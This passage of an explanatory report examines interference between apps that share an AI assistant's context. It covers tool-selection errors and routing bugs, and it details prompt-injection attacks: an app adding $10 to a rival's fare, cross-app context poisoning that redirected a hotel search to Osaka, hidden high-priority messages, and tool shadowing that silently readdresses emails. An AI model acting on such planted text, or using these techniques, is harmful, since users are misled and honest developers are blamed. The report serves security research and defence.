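Even if training made the model obey every ranking perfectly, a fixed ranking would pick the same winner for every query on which two apps conflict. If Symptom Solver ranked above Creative Muse, a user who asked for a story would get an objective and factual one. If Creative Muse ranked higher, a user with chest pain might get a story. Adding more levels to the ranking can't help, because the correct order depends on the query.

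The model needs a rule about scope, meaning which requests, and which parts of a response, each instruction governs. Wallace and colleagues included a simple version when they treated a question about fluid dynamics as misaligned for a car sales assistant. But that assistant's system prompt defined a single job, while an assistant with many apps has many jobs, and a user can move between them in one sentence.

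OpenAI has argued against training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because the company would then have to make very broad moral judgements. A scope rule, such as applying a calendar app's time zone rule only to calendar entries, requires no moral judgement.

Developers could perhaps adapt the method that Wallace and colleagues used for misaligned instructions to train models to apply each app's instructions only to that app's tasks. For a medical question, the target answer would be the one the model gives when Creative Muse is absent. Developers would need to know which app each piece of text belongs to and which app each request concerns. If a user asked the model to find a flight and add it to the calendar, the target answer would have to use airport time in the list of flights and home time in the calendar entry.

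Some conflicts would remain even then. If the user asks for one timetable that combines flights and appointments, both time zone rules apply to the same table. The assistant would need a default for such cases or have to ask the user.

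## Overlapping tools and calls to the wrong app

A second app can change which app acts on a request, as well as what the model writes. Suppose a user connects work and personal email apps and asks the assistant to tell the team about Monday's deadline. Both apps can send the message, so the assistant may send it from the wrong account even if the apps' instructions don't contradict each other.

### From a request to a tool call

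*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces a question about Apple's third-quarter income through an assistant with a finance app. The client, the part of the assistant that communicates with MCP servers, first requests a list of tools from each server. It puts each tool's name, description and input schema into the context. The input schema lists the arguments the tool accepts, such as a date or a city. The model picks `get_financial_statement` and fills in Apple's ticker symbol and the type of statement. The client then passes the call to the finance app's server, as in the flight search.

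The model has no access to the code behind a tool, so it has to choose tools by their names, descriptions and schemas. A second app can cause problems at each step in this choice.

| Step | What a second app can change |
|---|---|
| The client lists the tools | The list gets longer, and two tools may have the same name |
| The model picks a tool | The second app's description may seem to fit the request as well or better |
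| The model fills in the arguments | The model may use a value or format that belongs to the other app |
| The client routes the call | The call may go to the other app's server |
| The response enters the context | A long response may leave too little room for the other app's text |
| The model plans its next step | The model may assume that a change in one app also applies in the other |

The flight booking that included the user's heart surgery went wrong at the third step, after the model had picked the right app.

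### Microsoft's survey of 1,470 servers

Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* defines tool-space interference as a situation where reasonable tools or agents make a system less effective when they are present together. The system might take more steps, cost more to run or fail at the task. In the summer of 2025, Microsoft researchers surveyed public MCP servers for features that could cause such problems.

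The researchers sampled servers from Smithery, a registry of more than 7,000, and picked popular ones by hand from Docker MCP Hub. They started each server and excluded any that were empty, failed to start or had the same features as another. A program, MCP Interviewer, recorded the tools on the remaining 1,470 servers, and GPT-4.1 planned test calls. Many popular servers require authorization, which limited this testing.

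The survey found name collisions among 775 tools, about 6% of the 12,643 in the catalogue. The most common shared name was `search`, which appeared on 32 servers, followed by `get_user` and `execute_query` on 11 each. Other tools with similar functions had slightly different names, such as `websearch`, `web_search` and `search_web`.

MCP Interviewer successfully called 1,312 tools, and most returned 98 tokens or fewer. One returned an average of 557,766 tokens, more than GPT-5's context of 400,000. Sixteen returned more than 128,000, the limit for GPT-4o. In a shared context, even a response that fits may leave little room for other apps' instructions and results. MCP sets no limit on the length of responses, but a client can shorten long ones before the model reads them.

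Microsoft inspected the servers individually, so these counts show how common the conditions for interference are, not how often an assistant with several servers fails. The report's performance figures come from other people's work. They include losses of up to 85% with large sets of tools and up to 91% with overly long responses, and a 47% improvement from simplifying tools' arguments.

The 85% figure probably comes from Kate and colleagues (2025). *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (Gillespie and Perry, 2026) reports that Kate and colleagues measured drops of 7 to 85% in tests with 49 to 741 tools. The upper end is a poor guide to any particular assistant because the range is so wide.

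Tools overlap in function much more often than they share a name. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) sorted 1.3 million tools by function in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* and found that 98.5% had at least one alternative. For example, eighteen tools from different servers send a message through Gmail. In a sample check, however, only 85% of pairs in the same category did comparable jobs. An alternative matters only if the user has connected both apps.

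### The right tool on the wrong server

A call can reach the wrong app because the model chose the wrong tool or because the client misrouted a correct call. Users of Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, have reported the second fault.

*CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Cursor's forum about a version from November 2025, describes two servers whose tools had the full names `mcp_serverone_mytool` and `mcp_servertwo_mytool`. Calls to the second tool always went to the first server. The poster was running commands with full administrator rights on several machines, so a command meant for one machine could have done serious damage on another.

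The user suspected that Cursor stored only the last part of the name, `mytool`, and sent every call to the first server that had a tool by that name. A staff member said this analysis looked accurate and that at least one other user had seen the same problem. The user solved the problem by adding `_linux` to one tool's name. In a later thread, *MCP Tool Routing Ignores Server Name*, staff called the problem a known issue and said the team was working on a fix.

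Logs can show which kind of error occurred. If the model output `mcp_servertwo_mytool` and the first server ran the command, the client is at fault. If the model output `mcp_serverone_mytool` when the user meant the second server, the model made the mistake.

Clients add prefixes to tool names because model providers' interfaces reject requests in which two tools have the same name, as Easterbrook and Payne explain in *Tool-space Interference*. At the time of the survey, MCP had no formal way to keep such names apart, so each client developed its own. Claude Code, for example, adds a unique identifier to each tool's name, while OpenAI's Agents SDK stops with an error if two tools share a name.

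A prefix prevents routing faults only if the client uses the full name when it sends the call. Cursor showed the model the full names, but apparently ignored the prefix afterwards. Splitting the full name to recover the server isn't reliable either, because both server and tool names can contain underscores. The name `mcp_sales_team_search` could refer to the tool `team_search` on a server called `sales`, or to `search` on `sales_team`. The Cursor user suggested keeping a table that links each full name to its server and reporting an error if a name appears twice.

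Even perfect routing can't correct a bad choice by the model. Microsoft's examples of similar names include `brave_web_search` and `tavily_web_search`. Both names identify the provider, but a user's request to look something up gives the model no reason to prefer either one. The choice may not matter much for a web search, but with two email apps it determines which account sends the message and which company handles it.

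### Choosing from a longer list

Gillespie and Perry measured how the tools chosen by GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed as the number available grew from 51 to 584. The full set came from a working office assistant with 110 apps, which they call agents. Several apps did similar jobs, such as Gmail and Outlook for email.

The measure, F1, falls when the model picks an unsuitable tool or misses a suitable one. When the user named the app, as in a request to "send a Gmail", scores stayed above 90% at every catalogue size. When the user only described the need, scores fell by 16 to 23 percentage points as the catalogue grew. GPT-5.4's score fell from 58.2% to 42.1%.

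These scores make the models look worse than they would to a user. A model loses points for choosing Gmail but not Outlook when either would do, and the average number of suitable tools per request doubled from 1.6 to 3.2 as the catalogue grew. With all 584 tools, GPT-5.4 still chose at least one suitable tool for 69% of requests. But the share of its picks that were suitable fell from 68% to 60%, even though having more suitable tools should have made it easier to pick one.

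GPT-5.4's score rose from 42.1% to 52.5% when a search system first narrowed the 584 tools to 20. Gillespie and Perry also tried a shortlist that always contained every suitable tool, with random others filling the remaining places. The score was higher with this shortlist but still fell from 79.0% to 68.8% as the catalogue grew, partly because the model missed some of the additional suitable tools. Loading tools on demand can therefore reduce the problem, but similar tools can still end up on the same shortlist.

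With the full list, the model's most common error was choosing a general-purpose app for a request that a specialised app should have handled. This happened in 19% of its picks with the full list and 4% with the shortlist. Creative Muse caused trouble with an instruction that applied to every query. Similarly, a tool that seems suitable for everything can lead the model to pass over one that does a single job well.

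The decline also appeared across 1,435 real requests, where three linguists had judged which tools suited each one. GPT-5.4's score fell from 42.2% with 120 tools to 27.9% with 584. The tools all came from a single product and many overlapped, so an assistant with more varied apps might do better.

Other tests found smaller losses. *HumanMCP* (2026) reports that small models such as GPT-4o-mini dropped about 10 points when the number of tools rose from 10 to 100. In *MCPAgentBench* (2025), larger models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 declined only slightly as the number of irrelevant tools grew. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Luna 100 tasks. On average it met 76.4% of a task's requirements with the original tools, 75.6% with 30 extra tools and 70.0% with 50 extra. It passed 61, 64 and then 54 tasks, differences small enough to be due to chance.

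A model can choose the wrong tool even from a very short list if another tool closely resembles the right one. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with lists that varied in length according to the request. The model chose the right tool 93.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% when it always saw five tools. The gap was larger, 76.8% to 60.9%, when the search system had ranked another tool above the right one. According to *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), Anthropic also found that the most common failures were choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong arguments, especially when tools had similar names.

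### How wording changes the choice

When several tools can do the same job, the model may choose between them based on their descriptions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Docs to Descriptions* with ten groups of five real MCP servers. The servers in each group had the same function, such as managing files or calendars. In each group, they rewrote one server's description and left the other four unchanged. The new description corrected errors, explained when to use the tool, and covered its arguments, return values and side effects.

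They then gave GPT-4o mini 100 requests per group and recorded which server it chose. Random identifiers replaced the tools' names so that only the descriptions could influence the choice. The model chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. Results for individual groups ranged from 65% to 81%.

The other four servers therefore shared the remaining 28%, an average of 7% each, although their text had not changed. One app's description affected how often the model used the others, which is interference in the choice of action. A hostile developer could exploit the same effect, but here an honest improvement caused it.

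The size of the effect is less certain, because Wang, Li and colleagues compare the 72% with random choice, not with how often the model chose the same server before the rewrite. If that server already had one of the better descriptions, the rewrite contributed less. GPT-4o mini is also an old, small model, and real tool names would give it more information to choose by.

A separate test compared versions of a description that were good or poor in one respect at a time. Clearly stating the tool's purpose and when to use it had the largest effect, raising the selection rate from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accuracy raised it from 7.1% to 15.9%, and conciseness changed it by only 1.5 percentage points. A clear statement of purpose mattered even more for very short requests such as "Read file", presumably because they gave the model so little information.

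Poor descriptions are common. Wang, Li and colleagues collected 10,831 servers in March 2025 and used a model to compare the descriptions with the code. They found wrong explanations of arguments in 3,449 cases and missing descriptions of return values in 3,093. They also report repeated tool names for 73% of servers. Microsoft's survey found 6%, but it counted individual tools and had removed servers with identical features.

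Hasan and colleagues examined 856 tools from 103 servers and found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions. They counted omissions as defects, such as not stating a tool's limitations, so many of these descriptions may be incomplete without being misleading. But 56% didn't clearly state what the tool was for, which is the information a model most needs to choose between two similar apps.

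A vague description can also lead the model to pass the wrong arguments to a tool. Hasan and colleagues describe a stock-price tool whose description calls for either a period or "start and end", without giving the exact names or format of the two dates. In their example, a user asks about one month, but the model requests several years of prices because it lacks those details. If a calendar app in the same context gives its dates as day, month and year, the model might copy that format for the stock tool, even if that tool needs the year first.

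More detailed tool descriptions are not always better. When Hasan and colleagues filled in everything missing from the descriptions, the median success rate rose by 5.85 percentage points, but the agents took 67% more steps and performance got worse in 16.67% of cases. Shorter versions often worked about as well as the full ones.

### A change in one tool that doesn't reach another

Apps can also interfere even when the model chooses a suitable tool and the client sends the call to the right server. Microsoft's example is Magentic-One, a system whose agents can browse the web, write code and use a terminal. If someone adds GitHub's MCP server, the system can work on the same software project through GitHub's website, the terminal or the new server.

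Programmers often keep different versions of a project on separate branches. If Magentic-One changes the branch in the browser, the terminal stays on the old one. Suppose the system selects a test branch on the website and then saves new code from the terminal. The code may go to the main branch, even though the context contains a report, true only of the browser, that the branch has changed. Similarly, permission to use the MCP server doesn't log the browser in.

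The same thing could happen with two calendar apps. The assistant adds a dentist's appointment to the user's personal calendar, then later checks only the work calendar and tells a colleague that the afternoon is free. Both apps work correctly, but the model treats the two calendars as one.

A shared context can make this mistake more likely because it puts both apps' outputs in a single history. The model can reduce the risk by checking the current state of the app it is about to use, such as checking which branch the terminal is on before saving the code. Each check adds a call, and the model first has to infer that the two tools' states might differ. Microsoft describes the problem but did not measure how often it occurs.

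## When one app sets out to steer another

The developers of Creative Muse and Symptom Solver had nothing to gain from the conflict between their apps. But a developer might benefit a lot from interfering with a competing app, and can do so in the same way, by putting the right text into the shared context.

### Ten dollars on a rival's fare

Wu and colleagues built two ride-sharing apps, Metro Hail and Quick Ride, and installed both on VanillaGPT, their assistant with a shared context. Metro Hail was an ordinary app, but Quick Ride included an instruction for the model to add $10 to any fare that Metro Hail reported. When the user asked for the cheapest ride, the model got a fare from each app and raised Metro Hail's by $10 before comparing them.

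Suppose Metro Hail charges $24 and Quick Ride charges $30. The user sees $34 for Metro Hail and $30 for Quick Ride, books Quick Ride, and pays $6 more than necessary. The trick changes the choice only when Metro Hail is cheaper by less than $10, but fares for the same trip are often that close.

When Wu and colleagues isolated the apps, both fares came through unchanged. Quick Ride's instructions reached only the model instance that ran Quick Ride, and a separate instance with no app installed compared the results. Quick Ride could no longer alter Metro Hail's fare, though it could still have misreported its own.

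This was a single demonstration. On a much larger set of attacks, about a fifth succeeded against VanillaGPT.

### The confused deputy

Quick Ride had no access to Metro Hail's server and didn't need it, because the model handled both apps' results and followed Quick Ride's instructions while doing so.

Security researchers call this kind of problem a confused deputy, a term from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. The deputy is a program that has more authority than the party making a request, and that party tricks it into misusing that authority. For example, a malicious web page that has no access to a user's account on another site can make the user's logged-in browser send a request to that site.

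Wang and colleagues apply the term to ChatGPT. An app can run its own tools but can't call another app's. The model can call the tools of every app the user has connected, so an app that influences the model can use all the others indirectly. For example, an app without permission to send email might get the model to send a message through the user's email app.

The email app can't easily detect this. It receives a properly formed request from the user's assistant, under a login the user approved, and nothing in the request shows which text prompted the model to make it. Checking permissions doesn't help, because the assistant has permission to send email.

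In the web example, the browser follows fixed rules, and developers can block the attack by requiring a secret code that the malicious page doesn't have. But the model's actions depend partly on natural language, some of which the attacker writes. Willison made a similar point about MCP in April 2025, warning that LLMs are extremely vulnerable to confused deputy attacks because they act on any text that sounds convincing enough.

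### From Tokyo to Osaka

To test the attack on ChatGPT itself, Wang and colleagues wrote a malicious app for finding tourist attractions and a harmless one for booking hotels, then connected both to their own accounts.

The user asked for viewpoints near Tokyo. The attractions app returned a genuine list, but it also added a message to the conversation that changed the destination for later hotel searches to Osaka. The only visible trace was a harmless-looking closing sentence. When the user then asked for hotels, the model called the hotel app with Osaka as the location, and the app correctly returned hotels there.

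The attractions app sent its message through a function that OpenAI provides to every app. Apps normally use it to ask the model for help after running a tool. For example, a language-learning app uses it to request a review sentence after a vocabulary quiz. Wang and colleagues found the function in 75 of the 888 apps in ChatGPT's directory, so removing it would break features that people use.

They call the attack cross-app context poisoning. It is a form of indirect prompt injection in which one app's text stays in the conversation and later affects what the model does with another app. The delay makes the attack harder to trace, because by the time the user sees hotels in the wrong city, the attractions app may have been idle for several turns.

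The function also accepted two undocumented options, one that gave the app's message the priority of a system message and one that hid the message from the user. With both, a third-party app could issue a hidden instruction that outranked the user's own. Wang and colleagues found no third-party app using either option, and think the options probably exist for OpenAI's own apps. The basic attack worked without them.

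### Waiting for the user or acting at once

The Osaka attack takes effect only when the user makes a request, and then changes how the model carries it out. Wang and colleagues call this the conditional style. They also tested an imperative style, in which the message makes the model call the hotel app immediately, although the user hasn't asked for a hotel.

An attentive user is more likely to notice the imperative style because the assistant does something the user didn't ask for. But this style could do more immediate damage if the other app can send a message, submit a form or confirm a booking. Wang and colleagues consider the conditional style more reliable because the user's request has already given the model a reason to call the other app.

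Both styles worked on all six models the researchers tested in May 2026, from o3 to GPT-5.5 Thinking. GPT-5.2 Thinking treated the app's message as if it came from the user, so the researchers had to adapt the text. The other five gave the message the same low rank as a tool's output but still acted on it. Training on the instruction hierarchy was evidently not enough to stop the attack.

The results give little indication of how often the attack would succeed. Wang and colleagues ran several fresh conversations for each model and style, but they report only that the attack worked, without the number of attempts or a success rate. The reported results could therefore look the same for a model where the attack worked occasionally and one where it worked every time.

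The hotel app was also very simple. It had a single search tool, which made the change of city easy to detect. A commercial app might display the city prominently, and a user who had been reading about Tokyo would have a good chance of noticing the change. The model might also have several hotel apps to choose from.

Finally, the researchers never submitted the malicious app to OpenAI's store, so they didn't test whether it would pass review. OpenAI's rules forbid app text that conceals behaviour or directs unauthorised actions. Wang and colleagues argue that reviewers could easily miss a violation, because an app can fetch its message text from its developer's server while running. The developer could keep that text harmless during review and change it afterwards. This is plausible, but only an attempt to publish such an app would show how good the review is.

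### Which channels reached the model

Blocking one function wouldn't help much if an app could get the same text to the model by another route. Wang and colleagues therefore tried the other ways an app can send text to ChatGPT, using GPT-5.5 Thinking.

| Channel | Did it influence the model? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up message from the app | Yes | The text entered the conversation and changed later behaviour |
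| Follow-up message with system priority | Yes | The model treated the text as a high-ranking instruction |
| Suggested reply to the user | Yes, if the user sent it | The preview didn't always show the full text |
| Tool description | Yes | The model consulted it when deciding how to use tools |
| Structured data in a tool's output | No | The text reached the model, which resisted every version tried |
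| Plain text from a tool with a visual interface | No | ChatGPT removed the text before the model could read it |
| Saved state of the app's interface | No | The data stayed with the interface |
| An app calling its own tool | No evidence | The app sent the text, but nothing showed that the model acted on it |

Two other channels had no effect. One carried its text outside the prompt, and the other depended on a feature that ChatGPT had not implemented.

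The model's resistance to structured tool output is encouraging, because developers have trained models to distrust instructions there. But low rank can't fully explain the resistance, since the ordinary follow-up message ranked about as low and still worked. The researchers may also have missed a version of the structured output that would have worked.

Tool descriptions are harder to secure. According to Wang and colleagues, they have roughly the same level of trust in ChatGPT as a developer's instructions. A platform could remove the follow-up function with some loss of functionality in its apps, but it can hardly remove tool descriptions, because every tool needs one and the model has to rely on it to use the tool properly.

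### Tool shadowing

A harmful tool description can work even if the model never uses the tool. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with the code editor Cursor in its report *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025).

Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of Invariant Labs connected two MCP servers to Cursor. The trusted server had a tool for sending email. The other had a tool for adding numbers, whose description also contained instructions about the email tool. When the user asked Cursor to send an email, Cursor addressed it to the attacker, even if the user had named someone else.

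The attack didn't require the user to add any numbers. Cursor had put both tool descriptions in the context, so the agent followed the instruction when it used the email tool. It didn't mention the change in its reply, and the attacker's address appeared only in the details of the tool call. Invariant Labs calls this attack tool shadowing.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol doesn't isolate servers from one another by default, which is why a shared context makes the attack possible. The catalogue also lists a less conspicuous version, in which the model adds a blind-copy recipient to an email. The intended recipient still gets the message, so neither the sender nor that recipient has an obvious reason to suspect anything.

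*MCP-DPT* (2026) also uses "tool shadowing" for a malicious tool whose name and description imitate a trusted one. The model then calls the wrong tool, whereas in Invariant Labs' attack it calls the right tool with the wrong recipient. Checking for duplicate names would catch some imitations but not the number-adding tool.

Checking a description when the user installs a server may not be enough, because the developer can change it later. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull and recommends that assistants detect changes to a description after the user has approved it. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from 2025, in which an email package called postmark-mcp behaved properly for fifteen versions before an update began secretly sending out the messages it processed. The package misused data passing through its own tool, so it wasn't a case of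 shadowing, but it shows that a developer can build up a clean record and then abuse it.

The Cursor experiment demonstrated the attack but gave no success rate, and Invariant Labs, which sells tools for protecting AI agents, had a commercial interest in the subject. Other researchers have since measured similar attacks.

### How often these attacks succeed

*MCPXKIT* (2025) reports that shadowing attacks that changed the behaviour of harmless tools succeeded more than 70% of the time, and attacks that replaced one tool with another more than 80%. The researchers ran each case ten times, so the result for any single case has a wide margin of error.

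*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) found that attacks from one malicious server succeeded more often when the user had connected more servers. The success rate was 58.4% with two servers, including the malicious one, and 78.3% with five. The rate at which the attack spread to other servers' operations also rose, from 34.2% to 72.4%.

The larger number of possible victims could explain the whole second increase, without any greater risk to each honest server. The attacker has one possible victim when there are two servers and four when there are five. If each had an independent 34.2% chance of being affected, the chance of at least one being affected would be about 81%, which is higher than the measured rate. For the user, though, each additional app is another one that could be affected.

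A system prompt warning the model not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation helped only a little, lowering the success rate of attacks across servers from 61.3% to 47.2%. With the protocol changes proposed in the same paper, the success rate was 8.7%.

Models differ considerably in how easily a tool's text influences them. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested a related attack, measuring how often the model called a malicious tool added through WebMCP, a proposed standard for letting websites offer tools to AI agents.

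| Model | Calls to the malicious tool |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus | 38% |

None of the models called the added tool when it had a neutral name and description, which means the attack depended on the wording. In the runs summarized in the table, the agents still completed 81% of the users' tasks on average, so many users would have had no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

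These figures measure whether a model can be led to use a malicious tool, which isn't quite the same as shadowing. A model that avoids the malicious tool might still follow that tool's description when using a legitimate one. The studies also count success differently, so their rates don't show whether models became safer or more vulnerable between 2025 and 2026.

### Why the innocent app gets the blame

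The user who wanted a hotel in Tokyo sees a list from the hotel app in which every hotel is in Osaka. The user would naturally conclude that the hotel app is unreliable. The attractions app provided a good list of viewpoints, which is probably all the user remembers about it.

If the user complains, the hotel app's developer will find that its server received a request for hotels in Osaka and answered it correctly. The developer cannot see the conversation that led to the request, so it will probably reply that the user must have asked for Osaka. Metro Hail's developer could not see the conversation either, and would have records of a correct fare that the user never saw.

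Wang and colleagues identify three parties that suffer. Users may book the wrong hotel or act on false information. Honest developers may lose customers and their reputation over errors they didn't make. The platform loses trust, because users who know that language models make mistakes may blame the result on a hallucination. Those users are unlikely to report a security problem, so the platform may not learn that it has one.

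This gives a dishonest developer a motive beyond stealing data. A malicious app could make the model avoid a competitor altogether, for example by returning an apology whenever the user asks for a hotel. The competitor's server would receive no requests, so it would record no errors. Its developer might notice a drop in business but would have trouble finding out why.

Wang and colleagues did not test this, nor three other attacks that they think the same channel allows:

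- saving a false preference in ChatGPT's memory
- including one app's private data in a summary that goes to someone else
- displaying a message that appears to come from the platform

The memory attack could be especially hard to trace, because the false preference might remain after the user disconnects the app. Whether the attack would work depends on how ChatGPT selects what to save to memory.

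Better records could help assign blame correctly. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (June 2026) says that administrators of business accounts can export logs that give the name of each app, the request it received and an identifier for the conversation. In the Tokyo example, an administrator could confirm that ChatGPT had sent "Osaka" to the hotel app and see that the attractions app had run earlier in the same conversation. That would at least clear the hotel app and suggest checking the attractions app next. Ordinary users don't have these logs.

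### How OpenAI responded

Wang and colleagues reported the follow-up function and its undocumented options to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report but ruled it outside the scope of its bug bounty programme. At the time, the programme classed prompt injection as a model behaviour issue, not as a flaw in the platform. Third-party apps could still use the function and its undocumented options in May.

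OpenAI's classification has some basis, since the attack fails if the model ignores the planted text. But the platform lets one app's text reach a model with access to all the others. Wang and colleagues argue that better training can make the attack less likely but can't rule it out. They recommend removing the undocumented options at once, labelling every app message with its source, and eventually giving each app its own context. Even then, they expect that checking the text apps return would remain a problem.

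OpenAI's June whitepaper describes hidden messages from apps to the model as an intended feature. An app can use one to report, for instance, which filters the user has selected in its interface. According to the whitepaper, OpenAI monitors these messages and treats them as untrusted third-party input. If it treats every hidden message this way, an app should no longer be able to give one the priority of a system message, as Wang and colleagues could in May.

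The whitepaper also says that ChatGPT must get the user's explicit confirmation before it takes a consequential action. This helps defend against the imperative style, because the user could reject an unexpected booking. It may help less against the conditional style, because searching for hotels is unlikely to count as consequential. The user might be asked to confirm only when booking, and would then have to notice that the hotel was in Osaka.

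Business administrators can also restrict the values that the model may pass to a tool, for example by allowing email only to addresses at the company's domain. ChatGPT would then block a message redirected to an outside attacker, whatever text had influenced the model. This wouldn't have protected the hotel search, because Tokyo and Osaka are both valid destinations and a fixed rule would have to allow both, whichever one the user wanted.

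If OpenAI decides that an app is malicious, it can disable the app immediately and remove it from the directory. But someone first has to identify the malicious app, and users who blame the hotel app will report that one instead.

OpenAI also tries to stop harmful descriptions before publication. Its ban on manipulating how the model uses other apps would cover Quick Ride. As of August 2026, its developer documentation also prohibits descriptions that tell the model to use a tool more broadly than the tool's purpose and the user's request justify. That rule might apply to an honest but overbroad app such as Creative Muse.

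## How isolated execution works, step by step

OpenAI's rules against manipulative and overbroad descriptions protect users only if a reviewer recognises a violation. Isolated execution depends less on reviewers because it limits what an app's instructions can affect, whether the developer is careless or malicious.

To test the idea, Wu and colleagues built IsolateGPT, the isolated counterpart of VanillaGPT. It consists of a central hub and any number of spokes. The hub, which is trusted, receives every request and chooses an app for it. Each spoke is a closed environment that runs one app with its own model instance and memory. Spokes can't contact each other directly, so anything one app needs from another has to go through the hub.

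Web browsers went through a similar change. They first relied on rules limiting access between websites, and developers began running sites in separate processes when those rules proved inadequate. Assistants are harder to divide up because their apps rely heavily on information from one another and from the user's earlier conversation. The apps also exchange this information in ordinary language, which a program can't check as easily as a fixed command.

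### The hub

The hub contains an operator, a planner and a memory. The operator is ordinary software with no language model. In a fixed sequence, it receives the request, gets a plan, fetches any data the app needs, starts the app's spoke and passes messages. Wu and colleagues chose fixed rules for the operator because it handles text from untrusted apps. A sentence such as "ignore your previous instructions" can mislead a language model, but the operator only delivers or drops it.

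The planner is a language model. It reads the request, the earlier conversation and the descriptions of the available apps, and determines whether the request needs an app. If it does, the plan lists a primary app, any secondary apps that might help, and the data they need. The plan also records whether one app depends on another's output.

If several apps could do the job, the planner can return more than one primary app, and the operator then prompts the user to choose. For example, if the planner lists both a user's work and personal email apps, the user could choose between them before the assistant tells the team about Monday's deadline. The user can also make the choice permanent, which avoids the prompt next time, but later messages would then go out from the same account, including any meant for the other one.

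The hub's memory records the user's interactions with every app, along with summaries and facts such as names and dates. The planner uses this memory as context, and the operator uses it to supply apps with data. For example, a user who has booked a trip can ask the assistant to cancel the meetings scheduled during the trip. The hub can give the calendar app the travel dates, even though that app wasn't involved in the booking.

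LlamaIndex's *Secgpt* documents a version of the system under its former name. In the source code there, the planner receives the user's query, information on all the tools and the contents of the hub's memory. The operator then receives only the query and the finished plan.

### The spokes

Each spoke has a model, a memory, and an operator made of ordinary software. The model reads the app's instructions and uses its functions, while the operator handles all communication with the hub.

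The dedicated model can be the same underlying model for every app. In the tests, both VanillaGPT and IsolateGPT used GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. A model has no record of a conversation beyond its context, so separate calls with separate contexts are enough to keep the apps' instructions apart. The design also allows different models, so a medical app could use one that its developer had trained on medical questions.

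The spoke's memory covers only the user's interactions with that app. When the app needs information that isn't in this memory, the hub can ask the user for it or, with the user's consent, supply it. The hub sends follow-up requests on the same topic to the same spoke.

A spoke's model makes its own plan for carrying out the request. To help with planning, the hub gives it a list of functions that apps in the store offer, such as web browsing or scheduling meetings. The list doesn't show which apps the user has installed, because a malicious developer could use that information to identify the user.

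### Separate contexts and separate processes

IsolateGPT separates both what each app's model reads and what each app's code can reach on the computer. Context isolation keeps one app's instructions and conversation out of another app's context. This prevents Creative Muse from changing the style of a diagnosis, and Travel Mate's model receives only the parts of the user's conversation with Health Companion that the hub passes on.

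Wu and colleagues isolate the hub and each spoke by running them as separate operating system processes. A process is a running program with its own area of memory. Two Linux facilities restrict these processes. Seccomp limits which services a process can request from the operating system, and setrlimit caps its processor time, its memory and the size of the files it can create. An app's code can also contact only its own root domain, so it can't send data directly to an unrelated server.

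Isolating apps' code and isolating their contexts each leave a gap without the other. ChatGPT Apps run on their developers' own servers, which separates their code at least as well as separate processes on one machine would. Wang and colleagues' attractions app still redirected a hotel search to Osaka, because both apps shared a context. If the contexts were separate but all the code ran in one process, a malicious app could perhaps read Health Companion's records directly. It might also rewrite the text that Symptom Solver's model was about to receive, without relying on a model to follow its instructions.

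The operating system also can't check whether a permitted action is the right one. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, this kind of isolation controls what running code can "see and consume". In their example, a program uploads students' grades, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, "cannot tell a right grade from a wrong one". Similarly, process isolation can prevent a travel app from opening another app's files, but it can't determine whether a booking form should mention heart surgery.

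An app can still misbehave inside its own spoke. If an email contains hidden instructions, the model that reads it may follow them. Wu and colleagues don't try to prevent this, but they try to stop it from spreading to other apps.

### How spokes exchange messages

If apps were fully separated, a user couldn't attach a file from one app to an email in another. Wu and colleagues therefore added the inter-spoke communication protocol, a procedure for passing messages through the hub. For each function that an app offers to others, the developer must declare a name and the data types of the request and response. Wu and colleagues assume that someone reviews these declarations before the app enters the store.

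An exchange has six steps:

1. The first spoke's operator tells the hub which function it needs.
2. The hub's operator returns the formats for the request and the response, with a temporary identifier for the spoke that will help.
3. The first spoke's operator sends a request in the right format.
4. The hub relays it to the second spoke.
5. The second spoke's operator sends back a response.
6. The hub relays the response to the first spoke.

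The messages in the first, third and fifth steps need the user's consent, given either at the time or in advance.

Only the operators send and receive messages. A spoke's model can write the content of a request, but the operators check that it has the declared format and drop it if it doesn't. The temporary identifier hides the other app's name and stops an app from inventing an exchange that the hub never arranged. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a determined developer might still work out from indirect clues which app is on the other side.

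How much the format helps depends on the type of data. A program may be able to check a date, a whole number or a web address without the user. A purely numeric fare can't contain an instruction, but a free-text field can. Wu and colleagues know of no automatic method that reliably catches malicious instructions in ordinary language, so they rely on the user for such messages.

### Emailing a file from cloud storage

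Wu and colleagues' main example is a request to email John Doe the file `annual_report.pdf` from an app called Cloud Drive. IsolateGPT handles the request as follows:

1. The hub's operator receives the request and passes it to the planner.
2. The planner picks the email app as the primary app and Cloud Drive as a secondary one, because the email depends on the file.
3. The operator looks in the hub's memory for data that the email app needs, such as John Doe's address. It starts the email spoke and, with the user's permission, gives it the request and the data.
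4. The email spoke's model reads these together with the email app's instructions. It plans the message and works out that it needs another app to get the file.
5. The email spoke's operator asks the hub for a function that retrieves files. The hub compares this with its plan, which includes Cloud Drive, and the user approves.
6. The hub's operator finds an app with that function and returns the formats. If the user has several suitable apps, or none, the user decides which to use or install.
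7. The email spoke's model fills in the file name, and its operator sends the request. With the user's consent, the hub passes it to the Cloud Drive spoke.
8. The Cloud Drive spoke's operator checks the format and gives the request to its own model, which retrieves the file through the app.
9. The Cloud Drive spoke's operator checks the format of the response and sends it to the hub. With the user's consent, the hub passes it to the email spoke, whose operator checks it again.
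10. The email spoke's model prepares the email. Sending it is irreversible, so the user has to approve it explicitly.
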